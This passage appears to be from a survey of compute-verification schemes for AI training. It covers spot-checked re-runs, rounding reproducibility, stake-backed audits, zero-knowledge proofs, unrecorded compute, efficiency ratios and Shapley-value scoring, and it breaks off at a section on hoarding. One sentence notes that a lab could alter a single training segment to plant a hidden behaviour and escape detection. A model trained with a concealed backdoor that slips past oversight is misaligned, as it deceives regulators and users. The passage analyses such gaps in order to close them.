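Suppose Lab A's chips stood idle for half the week and it invented that half of the record. A verifier who checked ten randomly drawn segments would miss the fraud about once in a thousand times. If the lab had invented only a tenth of the record, the verifier would miss the fraud 35% of the time with ten draws, and would need 29 to catch it with 95% probability. The number of draws needed does not grow with the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 steps, 29 segments are about 1.5% of the work.

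The experiments roughly matched the formula. Nguyen and colleagues trained 1,620 small models, some honestly and some with tampered data, tampered steps or missing steps. With ten draws, the check missed 31–49% of runs that were one-tenth fabricated, 2–4% of those that were three-tenths fabricated, and none of those that were half fabricated. They also tried to detect tampering without re-running training, by looking for oddities in the statistics a run produces. This caught some kinds of tampering. But when the forger copied statistics from a genuine stretch of training and added a little noise, the best detector ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

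These models had at most 500,000 parameters, and the ledger part has been designed but not built. The protocol as described also has some gaps. If the verifier announces its draws after each pass through the data, and the total is fixed at ten, the lab can count them and stop training after the tenth. The protocol doesn't yet require each segment to begin where the previous one ended, so a lab could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. Comparing fingerprints where the segments join would fix that. A lab that altered just one segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour, would have only a 1.5–12% chance of being caught.

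Re-running a step shows that the training was genuine, but not who did it or when. Zhao and colleagues address both problems by deriving the random seed, which sets the order of the training data, from the ledger's latest block and the trainer's identity. A run that uses this seed cannot have started before the block existed. Lab A therefore cannot enter a January run as a March one, or enter the same run under both its own name and Lab B's.

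### Why honest results differ

Computers round after adding decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but the format cannot hold that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the final sum is 0. Results differ between chips for the same reason. One short multiplication gave 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100.

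Over a long run, such differences accumulate until the weights diverge. Changing one weight changes the whole fingerprint, so an auditor who honestly repeats a step may get a completely different fingerprint from the lab's. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* rounds weights to eight decimal places before hashing them, which hides the smallest differences unless the two values fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

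Nguyen and colleagues compare the weights themselves and set a tolerance. They divide the distance between the re-run's final weights and the lab's claimed weights by how far the re-run moved the weights, so a segment that the lab never computed scores 1. For their image classifier, whose arithmetic was hard to reproduce, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment passed with a score of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, although the lab had computed only 35 of its 50 steps. The check also rejected 3% of the honest image-classifier runs.

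Zhao and colleagues want exact matches instead, relying on the shared random seed, which makes the order of the data repeatable but not the rounding. Where machines differ, they suggest high precision and a very small tolerance, but they ran their experiments on a single computer. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for running finished models, requires results to be identical down to the last bit, because otherwise a disagreement between two checkers could come from either fraud or rounding.

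A lab can force its chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down somewhat. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured a slowdown of 1.6% for short texts and 8.2% for texts four times as long, using a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

Badash and colleagues imitate the arithmetic of the lab's chips on an ordinary processor, without changing the chips. They worked out how several Nvidia chips add and round by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. An A100 adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight, whereas an H100 adds all sixteen at once. Their simulator matched the chips exactly on 100,000 random small matrix multiplications. It does not yet cover attention (the comparison of tokens with one another) or training spread over many chips, so it cannot replay a whole language-model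 run.

### Audits backed by stakes

A ledger with thousands of entries cannot re-run samples from all of them. It can audit a few at random and take a stake from anyone it catches, so that cheating loses money on average. Let g be the gain from a false entry, p the share of entries audited, d the probability that an audit detects a false entry, and S the stake. If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, cheating loses money when

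p × d × S > g

Suppose a false entry gains 10, audits cover 2% of entries, and an audit catches 95% of the false entries it covers. The chance of being caught is 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, so the stake must exceed 10 / 0.019, or about 526. If the scheme also takes back the gain, the cheat keeps it with probability 98.1%, and the stake must exceed 10 × 0.981 / 0.019, or about 516.

The stake is therefore more than fifty times the gain. If the gain were a $10 million allocation of compute, each lab would have to deposit over $516 million, which would exclude the small labs that many schemes are supposed to help. Doubling the audit rate roughly halves the stake.

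A partly false entry is harder to detect than a complete fabrication, but it may gain the lab less. If the gain is proportional to s, the share of the run that the lab fabricated, a stake large enough to deter a complete fabrication also deters partial ones, because the chance that k random checks detect the lie, 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, is at least s. This does not hold when a small lie brings the whole gain, as when a lab understates its total by 5% to stay below a threshold.

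Recent protocols choose quite different values:

| Protocol | What a cheat forfeits | How much gets checked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, no stake | The reward | 31 of 1,000 stages | Proof; tests on small image models |
| Zhao and colleagues, stake equal to the reward | The reward and the stake | 2 of 1,000 stages | Proof |
| *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* | A week's unpaid earnings | About 0.3 jobs per worker per day | Simplified model with example values |
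| *AuditFL* | A deposit for each update | Whether the update exists and has the right format | Prototype on a local test blockchain |

The first two rows apply Zhao and colleagues' formulas to a single case, with a reward of twice the training cost, no competition between trainers, and a 50% chance that checking a false stage exposes it. Zhao and colleagues aim for "incentive security", in which some cheating may escape detection but none of it is profitable.

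Their rule depends on verifiers checking the entries. But if the stakes deter everyone from cheating, a verifier can save money by approving every entry unchecked, which makes cheating profitable again. Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can avoid this "Verifier's Dilemma" as long as verifiers report only "pass" or "fail" and checking costs something. They propose that the trainer secretly run a fifth of the stages with one of two alternative seeds. Verifiers earn a reward for each such stage that they find and label correctly, which they can do reliably only by re-running it. Even in the most favourable case, the reward has to exceed 1.75 times the cost of re-running a stage. A public inspectorate with salaried staff could work without these rewards.

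*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* describes a system that avoids large deposits by holding back each worker's pay for seven days and confiscating it if an audit finds fraud. The more jobs a worker takes on, the more pay it has at risk, so a smaller share of its jobs needs auditing. This suits a network that runs finished models, where a worker may complete 2,000 small jobs a day. A lab that records two training runs a year on a ledger has no comparable stream of unpaid earnings to confiscate.

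The paper's result about false accusations also applies to training. If honest participants will accept losing at most 1% of their income to mistaken penalties, and cheating gains as much as the full payment, the rate of false accusations must be below 1% of the detection rate. Changing the stake or audit rate cannot fix a test that exceeds this limit. The spot-check that rejected 3% of honest image-classifier runs would exceed it, so its rejections should lead to a closer look rather than automatic confiscation.

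A stake also protects only against the faults that the scheme checks for. In *AuditFL*, Balla and Lalis (2026) built a ledger for federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send updates to a coordinator. A participant loses its deposit if its update is missing or has the wrong format, but not if the update is merely worthless. The smart contract divides the rewards according to the coordinator's scores without checking them. An outside auditor can recompute the scores only if the coordinator has published the test data or committed to a scoring procedure.

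### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

To re-run a training step, an auditor needs the weights and data, which rival companies and states would be unlikely to share. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A lab could use one to prove that a model with a certain fingerprint was trained on certain data, while keeping the model and the data secret.

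Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training process of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove how well the finished model performs on text that meets the auditor's requirements. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof took 131 seconds for the operations covered. The proof leaves out the training steps, so the work needed to produce it does not grow with their number. The method is therefore a confidential test of the finished model and provides no information about the compute used to train it.

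In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that proofs about the training itself are feasible even for the largest runs. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The new proposal puts the extra cost to the lab at roughly 2–10%. It is a design with cost estimates and a few measured components, and nobody has built the whole system. It would work as follows:

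1. Before training, the lab publishes commitments on a public ledger to its dataset, its initial weights and a private specification that lists every operation in a training step.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The lab trains for one step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the lab publishes the fingerprints. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, that makes 756 fingerprints a step.
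4. Devices on the cables between the machines fingerprint the traffic.
5. Once the record is frozen, the auditor reveals a random number to which it committed in advance. The number determines which steps, layers and individual results the lab must prove.

The devices in the fourth step matter because the lab supplies all the other fingerprints. Without the devices, it could invent a consistent record of computations that never happened. In the strongest version, the auditor owns the devices, which resemble those that Cankaya and colleagues propose. A weaker version uses network cards with signed software.

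To answer a challenge, the lab reloads the old weights, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results into a proof program. The program checks that the results match the published fingerprints, then recomputes a random sample of them rather than repeating the training. Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and the program samples 4,605 results from each multiplication it checks. If at least 1% of those results were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most about 10⁻²⁰. The design is meant to check the rounded decimal arithmetic that the chips performed, whereas earlier systems had to convert the model to a different kind of arithmetic first.

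For a compute ledger, the most useful feature is a running total. The lab can commit in advance to a maximum number of FLOP. Each proof then adds the FLOP of its step, as calculated from the specification, and fails if the total exceeds the maximum. The proposal also has ways to catch a lab that trains more than it declares:

- **A larger model.** Wider layers would not fit the committed weights, and additional layers would change the traffic between machines.
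- **More steps.** The devices would count more rounds of traffic than the ledger has entries.
- **More data.** If the lab used twice the declared data, half the steps would contain undeclared items, and seven random checks would expose this with 99% probability. Catching 10% more data would take 49 checks.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute total would cost $15,000–25,000 per run. Their estimates for general verification of a $100 million run are higher:

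| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and applied to one with 405 billion |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving sampled computations | About 0.33% | Estimate for some 10,600 challenges, mostly of single operations |
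| **Total** | **About 2–10%** | **Estimate** |

The total could well be higher. The fingerprinting software they now describe would add 1.6–3.3%, bringing the range to about 3–12%. Proving 500 to 1,000 complete steps, which they regard as the worst case against a resourceful cheat, would cost another $7–14 million. They measured the slowdown for only one way of dividing a model among chips. Another common method, which splits each layer across several chips, lost at least 64% of its communication speed when they forced it to give repeatable results. They expect most of this delay to overlap with computation but have not tested this in a full run.

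The proofs are cryptographic, but they cover only a sample of the steps. If 1% of the steps were false and the auditor sampled 1,000, the chance of missing them all would be about 4 in 100,000. But a sample of that size would have a 99% chance of missing a single false step among 100,000.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems but estimate that a proof of concept could be ready for use within about 36 months. The riskiest problem is the backward pass, for which nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof covering a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, and they say that failure would force a redesign. Hardware faults are another difficulty, because a run of this size might suffer 100 to 1,000 random errors that look the same as small acts of tampering.

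As described, the proposed proof program would also reject honest work done on an H100. The program checks additions one after another and rounds each result to the nearest number, but Badash and colleagues found in *Hawkeye* that an H100 adds sixteen products together and cuts off the extra digits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise that every type of chip needs its own version of the check, and *Hawkeye* supplies some of the detail for this. Given all these obstacles, 36 months looks optimistic.

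The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and only at a single site. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, and training spread over several data centres. Its network devices also cannot detect traffic between chips inside the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and because every later stage builds on a pre-trained model. But developers have been moving compute into later stages, so even if the design worked fully, a growing share of training compute would remain unverified.

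### Compute that nobody entered

Checks on ledger entries cannot detect jobs that a lab never entered. Suppose Lab A owns 2,048 H100s but enters only the jobs it ran on 512 of them. Its logs are consistent, the re-run segments match, and any zero-knowledge proof is valid. Random audits draw only from entries on the ledger, so they can never select a missing job, and no stake can deter a lab from leaving one out. *SciCheck* even lets researchers experiment off the ledger and enter only the runs they want verified.

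In a computing market, a customer who paid for a job keeps a record of it and can complain if it disappears from the ledger. A lab that trains its own model has no customer to do this. The devices in the zero-knowledge proposal would detect extra training only if its data passed through cables where auditors had installed them, so they would miss training in a building the auditors did not know about.

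Compute caps and rules against hoarding depend on a lab's total compute, including any the lab doesn't record. To check that total, an auditor needs a count of the lab's chips from a source other than the lab's own ledger entries. A network that pays for recorded work doesn't need this check, because it loses nothing when work goes unrecorded.

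## Scoring contribution by accepted models per unit of compute

Once a ledger holds checked compute totals, its members can compare what each of them produced with that compute. The simplest contribution score is the efficiency ratio:

efficiency ratio = accepted models ÷ compute consumed

An accepted model is a model or model update that the scheme's reviewers or tests have approved. The score should use the broad count of compute, which includes recomputation and failed runs.

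Scoring labs by accepted models per unit of compute rewards efficiency, because a lab that produces the same model with half the compute doubles its ratio. A scheme that rewards labs for the FLOP they use encourages them to use more. The ratio also reveals waste that a list of finished models would hide. If five labs compete to train a model for the same task and the scheme accepts only the winner's, the group's ratio counts one model against the compute used in all five runs. The ledger already records accepted models and compute, so a smart contract can calculate the ratio and any member can repeat the calculation.

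No published scheme appears to score its participants in exactly this way. The nearest relative comes from Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, a design for a blockchain whose keepers train models instead of solving Bitcoin's puzzles. It measures the efficiency of the whole network:

useful work ratio = training that goes into final models ÷ all training-related compute

In a network of five equal miners who compete on one task, this ratio is at most 20%. More generally, when miners compete, it can't exceed the largest miner's share of the computing power, which a secure network has to keep below a third or a half. Because compute appears in both the numerator and the denominator, a lab that wastes none scores 1 whether its models are large or small.

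The result depends on what the designers count as useful work. Cao and colleagues treat verifiers' re-running of training as overhead. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes a blockchain whose maintainers run trained models. It counts generating and checking proofs as useful work, and on that basis puts the blockchain's waste below 1%.

### One large model against ten small ones

Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to produce one accepted model, while a university group uses 10²³ FLOP in total to produce ten small ones.

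company: 1 ÷ 10²⁵ = 10⁻²⁵ models per FLOP

university group: 10 ÷ 10²³ = 10⁻²² models per FLOP

The group's ratio is 1,000 times higher only because its average model took 10²² FLOP and the company's took 10²⁵. When every run succeeds, the efficiency ratio is one divided by the average compute per run, so it doesn't measure how carefully either of them worked. The company might have been able to train the same ten small models with less than 10²³ FLOP, and the group might have been unable to train the large one. Whether the large model was worth its compute depends on what people can do with it.

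*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with DeepSeek-V3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 scored 30.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%. The paper estimates training compute at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. If a scheme accepted both models, Llama 2's ratio of accepted models to compute would be about 80 times higher. But the DeepSeek-V3 estimate looks wrong, because it is what the 6ND formula gives for all 671 billion parameters, when only 37 billion are active for each token. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and because the ratio depends directly on the compute estimate, this reduces the gap to a factor of four.

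Awarding points for quality does not remove the advantage of small models, because quality rises much more slowly than compute. Researchers often measure a language model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares two well-known studies of how loss falls as compute grows. In the study by Kaplan and colleagues, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.057. At that rate, 1,000 times the compute multiplies the loss by

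1,000^(−0.057) ≈ 0.67

so the company's model would have a loss 33% lower than each small model's. The Chinchilla study treated part of the loss as irreducible, meaning that no amount of training removes it, and found exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 for the rest. The company's 1,000-fold increase would then reduce the removable part by 66–71%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the irreducible part leads to a dramatic underestimate of the exponent, which favours the higher figures. But even a 71% reduction is a small return on 1,000 times the compute if the score divides one by the other. A lab that wanted the highest score would train the smallest model that the reviewers would accept.

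A scheme could try to correct for this by including a scaling exponent in its quality points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the exponent differs between experimental settings, so one agreed for text models could easily be wrong for image or speech models.

It is fairer to compare labs at equal quality. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which tests new training methods, uses a measure called the compute multiplier:

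compute multiplier = compute that a baseline method needs to reach the same loss ÷ compute actually used

If the baseline needs 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the company's model and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to match each of the group's, the company and the group both score 1.5. This score is much closer to what people usually mean by efficiency, but somebody has to establish the baseline. The largest model in that paper has 2.6 billion parameters and took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The company's run is more than 10,000 times larger, so the scheme's operators would have to extrapolate a long way or pay for very expensive reference runs.

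The baseline also has to be recent. Any competent lab would look efficient today compared with a baseline from 2023, because it can use techniques that others have since published. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* separates this shared progress from the other sources of improvement in models: more compute, a company's own methods, and features of the individual model.

### Failed experiments

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went to final runs at three companies. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

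If a ledger switched from counting only final training runs to counting all research, OpenAI's efficiency ratio would fall to about a tenth of its previous value, and MiniMax's to a little under a quarter. MiniMax's ratio would rise by a factor of 2.4 relative to OpenAI's, although neither company had changed how it worked. These figures are based on spending, and the effect in FLOP would probably be smaller because experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do. MiniMax's figure is also very uncertain, and falls to about 12% if a family of video models whose training cost is hard to estimate is excluded.

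A company that follows the leaders can skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere. Denain and Wu suggest that this may explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to tell whether the explanation is right. If it is, scoring companies by the efficiency ratio would penalise the leader for failed experiments that also helped its followers, and reward the followers for skipping them.

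*MAGNET* gives a detailed example of failures that may have been useful. Its automated research system tried to build a classifier for unsafe videos. The first 690 experiments used a neural network that made the whole decision, and the best reached 92.9% accuracy, below the 95.0% achieved by 350 lines of hand-written rules. The system then kept the existing video analysis and trained only the last step of the decision, eventually reaching 98.5%. In all, it tried about 5,000 configurations to produce one final model. The last 197 brought no improvement, which showed that it was time to stop.

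The paper maintains that the 690 experiments "were not wasted" because they pointed to the better approach. That is plausible, though the paper does not compare them with a shorter search that might have found the same answer. An efficiency ratio would count all 5,000 trials against the one accepted model, which could discourage research that saves compute in the long run. Epoch AI suggests that labs with little compute are more willing to risk trying unusual methods, while the leading labs may prefer proven ones because a failed run costs them much more. If every failure lowered a small lab's score, and with it next year's share of compute, the small lab would also have a reason to prefer proven methods.

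A scheme could soften this effect by averaging the ratio over several years or by excluding some research compute from the calculation. The exclusion needs a limit, or labs will label their ordinary training as research.

### Ways to inflate the ratio

The easiest way to raise the ratio is to produce many trivial models. A lab could take an accepted model, train it briefly on a little more data and submit the result as new. If the original took 10²² FLOP and the extra training took 10¹⁹, the second model's ratio is 1,000 times higher. The scheme can link each model to its predecessor and give credit only for the improvement.

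It can also weight models by difficulty or quality. *Gradients* (2025), which describes a market where miners compete to adapt existing models, multiplies scores by a weight based on the size of the task:

weight = 2 × √(billions of parameters × hours allowed), with a minimum of 1

Gradients gives a 70-billion-parameter model with ten hours of training a weight of 53, and a 1-billion-parameter model with one hour a weight of 2. It also gives the worst quarter of entrants a negative score, which penalises careless submissions. But weights based on size and time partly reward using more compute, which the efficiency ratio was meant to avoid. In Gradients the task sets both size and time in advance, but if labs could choose their own, they would have a reason to train larger models for longer. Weights based on measured performance avoid this problem.

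Repeated submissions can also succeed by luck. If a test passes 5% of worthless models, a lab that submits 100 of them can expect five acceptances. Even without such errors, a lab that keeps testing against the same data will gradually fit its models to that data, a risk that *MAGNET* acknowledges in its experiments. The scheme should therefore limit submissions or charge for them, and use fresh test data for the final decision.

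Leaving failures off the ledger can have an even larger effect. Suppose a lab carries out 100 runs of 10²¹ FLOP each and the reviewers accept ten of the models.

all runs entered: 10 ÷ 10²³ = 10⁻²²

only successful runs entered: 10 ÷ 10²² = 10⁻²¹

If a lab leaves out failed runs that used 90% of its compute, its score is ten times too high. To prevent this, the scheme can require labs to register each run before it starts, with a commitment to the plan and an upper limit on compute. The lab later records how much compute it used and whether the run succeeded, failed or was abandoned. If it records nothing by a deadline, the scheme counts the full limit as used. *LabFactory* (2026), a system for building and evaluating automated AI labs, already keeps similar records. Each job reserves part of a compute budget, which is later adjusted to match measured use, and the logs keep all attempts and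 show how each run ended.

Registration works only if the lab cannot do the runs in secret first. It could do all 100 runs unregistered, choose the best ten, then register and repeat those. A random seed taken from the ledger would prove that the ten repeats were new, but would not show whether there had been earlier runs. The lab would have used 110 runs' worth of compute and recorded only ten, so its ratio of accepted models to compute would be eleven times too high. Detecting this requires an independent count of how much compute its chips could have supplied, as with any other unrecorded compute.

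A lab might also shift compute to another account by having a subsidiary or friendly partner run the experiments, then entering only the final run under its own name. The ledger's total would still be correct, but the lab would look efficient and its partner wasteful. A partner that doesn't care about its own score loses nothing. The scheme can calculate a joint ratio for organisations under common control and require entries to name the experiments a model relied on. Informal help between separate organisations is much harder to detect.

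Finally, acceptance depends on the standard and on who applies it. Ten models might all beat a simple baseline when only one is good enough that someone wants to use it, so changing the standard from the first test to the second would alter the ratio tenfold. Reviewers might also approve their friends' models or exchange favours. Assigning reviewers at random makes this harder, and a hidden test reduces the influence of their opinions. Labs should commit to their models before the scheme releases the test data, as in Li and Dahmani's proposal. Cao and colleagues point out that this needs a deadline that everybody observes at the same time, which is hard to arrange on an open network.

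*MAGNET* has participants commit to a fingerprint of their results before revealing them, so nobody can copy another's answer, but participants can still agree on an answer beforehand. In open networks, wealth can also influence rewards. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of a large open AI network, tested ways to make rewards depend more on performance and less on stake, the tokens a participant has committed to the network. At its most favourable setting, one of the formulas raised the correlation between performance and reward only to about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect.

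### AICons, MAGNET and FLAI

Published scoring formulas combine several measures and differ widely in how they treat compute. *AICons* (Xiong, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a blockchain whose members jointly train a small model that chooses who adds the next batch of entries. *MAGNET* pays contributors of data, computing and models. *FLAI Protocol* (Yune and Balan, 2026) scores participants in federated learning. The table compares these schemes with the plain efficiency ratio.

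| Scheme | How it builds the score | Effect of doubling compute for the same result | Evidence for the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | Accepted models ÷ compute | Score halves | None published |
| AICons, by Xiong and colleagues | Average of three shares: accuracy, low energy use and network bandwidth | Energy share falls by up to half | Simulation of ten members on one server |
| *MAGNET* | Data quality, training compute and model quality, times a multiplier for the type of machine | Score can rise | Unit tests |
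| FLAI, by Yune and Balan | Product of quality, coverage, promptness, effort and reputation | No direct effect, but finishing later costs points | Prototype on ten servers, simulating up to 500 participants |

AICons comes closest to penalising waste. Its energy measure is the sum of 1/e over the members, where e is a member's energy use. If three members use 10, 10 and 1 units of energy, their contributions are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so the member that used 1 unit receives 83% of the energy share, and thus 28% of the total reward, for its energy use alone. A member can therefore earn a large reward by doing almost nothing. The efficiency ratio avoids this flaw because a lab with no accepted models scores zero however little compute it uses.

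Xiong and colleagues judge fairness by the ratio of each member's reward to its measured contribution. AICons sets rewards equal to contributions, so all ten simulated members had a ratio of exactly 1 by definition, while Bitcoin's method and others gave very uneven ratios. The comparison therefore shows that the other systems do not follow AICons's formula, not that the formula is fair. Members also measure energy use by logging in to one another's machines and reading figures that a dishonest owner might be able to falsify.

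*MAGNET* divides a fixed pool of rewards:

reward = pool × (T × C) ÷ (sum of T × C over all participants)

C is the participant's contribution score and T is a multiplier for their type of machine. T is 3 for machines that direct automated research, 1 for ordinary GPU machines, 0.3 for those that only store data or run models on a standard processor, and 0.1 for phones. If a research machine and a GPU machine have the same contribution score and share a pool, the research machine gets 75% of it. The contribution score includes training steps multiplied by model size, so using more compute raises the reward instead of lowering it. This suits a network that needs to attract machines, but it also means a participant can earn more by training for longer than necessary. *MAGNET* gives no formula for weighing compute against data quality and model quality, so nobody can yet calculate how strong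 this incentive would be.

The score in *Substituting Proof of Work in Blockchain with Training-Verified Collaborative Model Computation* (2025) is a weighted sum of the number of parameters a miner updated and the reduction in loss it achieved, each as a fraction of the highest figure for any miner. The choice of weights matters. With equal weights, a miner that updated the most parameters without reducing the loss would score 0.5, while one that achieved the largest reduction but updated a tenth as many parameters would score only 0.55.

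Yune and Balan avoid this by multiplying:

S = Q × C × (1 + βP) × N × R

Q is the quality of the update as judged by a few other participants, and C is the fraction of the task's categories that appear in the participant's data. P rewards early submission, and β sets the size of the bonus. N is the logarithm of a measure of effort, which tends to grow with dataset size, and R is a reputation based on past quality. If Q is zero, the update scores zero, however much effort went into it.

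Multiplying has drawbacks too. A hospital with excellent data on two of ten diseases would get a fifth of the score it would get with equally good data on all ten, even if nobody else had data on those two. Yune and Balan concede that fairness declines when participants have entirely different categories. Quality also counts almost twice, since a participant's reputation gradually approaches its usual quality. A participant with a steady quality of 0.9 would score 2.25 times as much as one with 0.6, though its quality is only 1.5 times as high. Because of the logarithm, someone who divided 10,000 units of effort among ten established accounts would score about 7.5 times as much in total as with one account, so the scheme relies on deposits or proof of resources to deter this.

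Of the three schemes, FLAI has the most informative tests. On a standard image-recognition task, the jointly trained model reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for ordinary averaging of the updates. Participants that contributed nothing received less than 1% of the rewards, but 8–10% without the reputation factor. Ten colluding participants gained at most 7%. When Yune and Balan also removed the coverage factor, the Gini coefficient of the rewards rose from 0.21 to 0.36. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 for equal shares to nearly 1 when one participant gets everything.) They take the lower figure as a sign of fairness, but equal rewards are fair only if contributions were about equal.

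### Marginal improvement and the Shapley value

A scheme can avoid choosing weights by scoring each participant's marginal improvement, which is the value of the model with the participant's work minus its value without that work. Gauntlet, a reward system from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), scores each update by its effect on the loss. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) outlines a similar method based on removing or replacing individual miners, but leaves the evidence for later papers. Under such a rule, a trivial model earns almost nothing, and no reviewer has to choose a pass mark.

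The difficulty is that one participant's improvement depends on who else took part. Suppose three labs each offer an update to a shared model, and the scheme measures the improvement in points on a test:

| Updates included | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| A alone | 12 |
| B alone | 12 |
| C alone | 6 |
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C | 24 |
| B and C | 24 |
| A, B and C | 24 |

Lab A and Lab B taught the model the same skill, so including both updates adds nothing over including one. Lab C's update adds 6 points on its own and 12 when the model also has that skill.

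If the scheme removes one lab at a time from the full group, removing Lab A or Lab B does not reduce the improvement, because either lab's update can replace the other's. Removing Lab C reduces it by 12 points. This method would give Lab C all the credit, although the improvement would have been only 6 points without A and B.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by imagining that the labs join one at a time and averaging what each adds over every possible order:

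| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| **Average** | **7** | **7** | **10** |

The three averages add up to 24, the whole improvement. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, participants who make the same difference to every group get the same share, anyone who never makes a difference gets nothing, and a participant's shares from separate tasks can be added together. By comparison, in some simulations in *Fairness in Proof of Team Sprint (PoTS)* (2025), dividing a team's reward equally gave the weakest machines in large teams the most reward per unit of computing performance.

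An exact calculation requires the value of every possible group, which means 8 groups for three labs, 1,024 for ten, and about two trillion for the forty-one institutions that keep Lab A's ledger. If each value required a new training run, the scoring would use far more compute than the work being scored. Federated learning can reduce the compute needed for scoring by merging different sets of finished updates and testing the results.

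Sampling some of the possible orders at random also reduces the computation. In *SwarmHarness*, a proposal for sharing idle computers, Jose (2026) expects 100 orders to bring the standard error below 1%. That seems optimistic, because Lab A's contribution in the example varies from 0 to 18 points depending on the order. With that much variation, 100 random orders would leave a standard error of about 0.7 points, or 10% of Lab A's score, and reducing it to 1% would take more than 10,000 orders. Jose also proposes estimating a machine's contribution to a chain of tasks from its share of the processing time, which would give a slower machine more credit for the same work. The proposal includes no experiments.

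Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, apply the Shapley value to image generation, where the contributors supply training images, models, fine-tuning work and prompts. They measure value by how closely a generated image resembles a target according to an AI model called CLIP. CLIP assigns some similarity even to unrelated images, so weak contributors received undeserved credit in small groups. The scheme therefore divides a contributor's credit in such groups by 101 if its value on its own is below a threshold. Shi and colleagues report that their results agree better with human judgments, which they also used to choose the threshold and the size of the penalty. The penalty can hurt contributors whose work is valuable mainly in combination. In the three-lab example, Lab C contributes the most, but any threshold between 6 and 12 points would reduce its value from 10 to about 0.1 before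 rescaling.

Duplicate submissions also remain a problem. If Lab A submitted its update under two names, its combined Shapley value would rise from 7 to 9 and Lab B's would fall to 4.5.

The Shapley value does not account for compute unless the designer adds it. Suppose Lab A used 10²² FLOP, Lab B used 10²³ and Lab C used 5 × 10²². Labs A and B still get 7 points each, although Lab B used ten times as much compute to teach the same skill. Dividing each lab's points by its compute gives 7, 0.7 and 2 points per 10²² FLOP. This shows Lab B's waste, but if the scheme distributed rewards in proportion to these scores, Lab C would get only 21% of the rewards despite making the most valuable contribution.

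Charging for compute works better than dividing by it. Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade model takes this form. A company chooses its compute x to minimise

1/xᵏ + a × x

The first term stands for the model's loss, and the second is a penalty of a per FLOP. The minimum is at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), so a higher penalty leads to smaller runs but does not push every company towards the smallest acceptable model. If the three labs lost half a point per 10²² FLOP, Lab A would keep 6.5 points, Lab B 2 and Lab C 7.5. Lab B would lose most of its credit because it used too much compute, and Lab C would still come first. The members would have to agree on the penalty, which means deciding how much compute a point of improvement is worth.

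## Telling compute hoarding from heavy use

Under a charge per FLOP, a lab that bought 10,000 chips and left them switched off would pay nothing. Its efficiency ratio would not get worse either, because the ratio counts only compute consumed. Detecting hoarding therefore requires identifying the chips a lab holds but does not use, and determining whether anyone else could have used them.

### Four things people call hoarding

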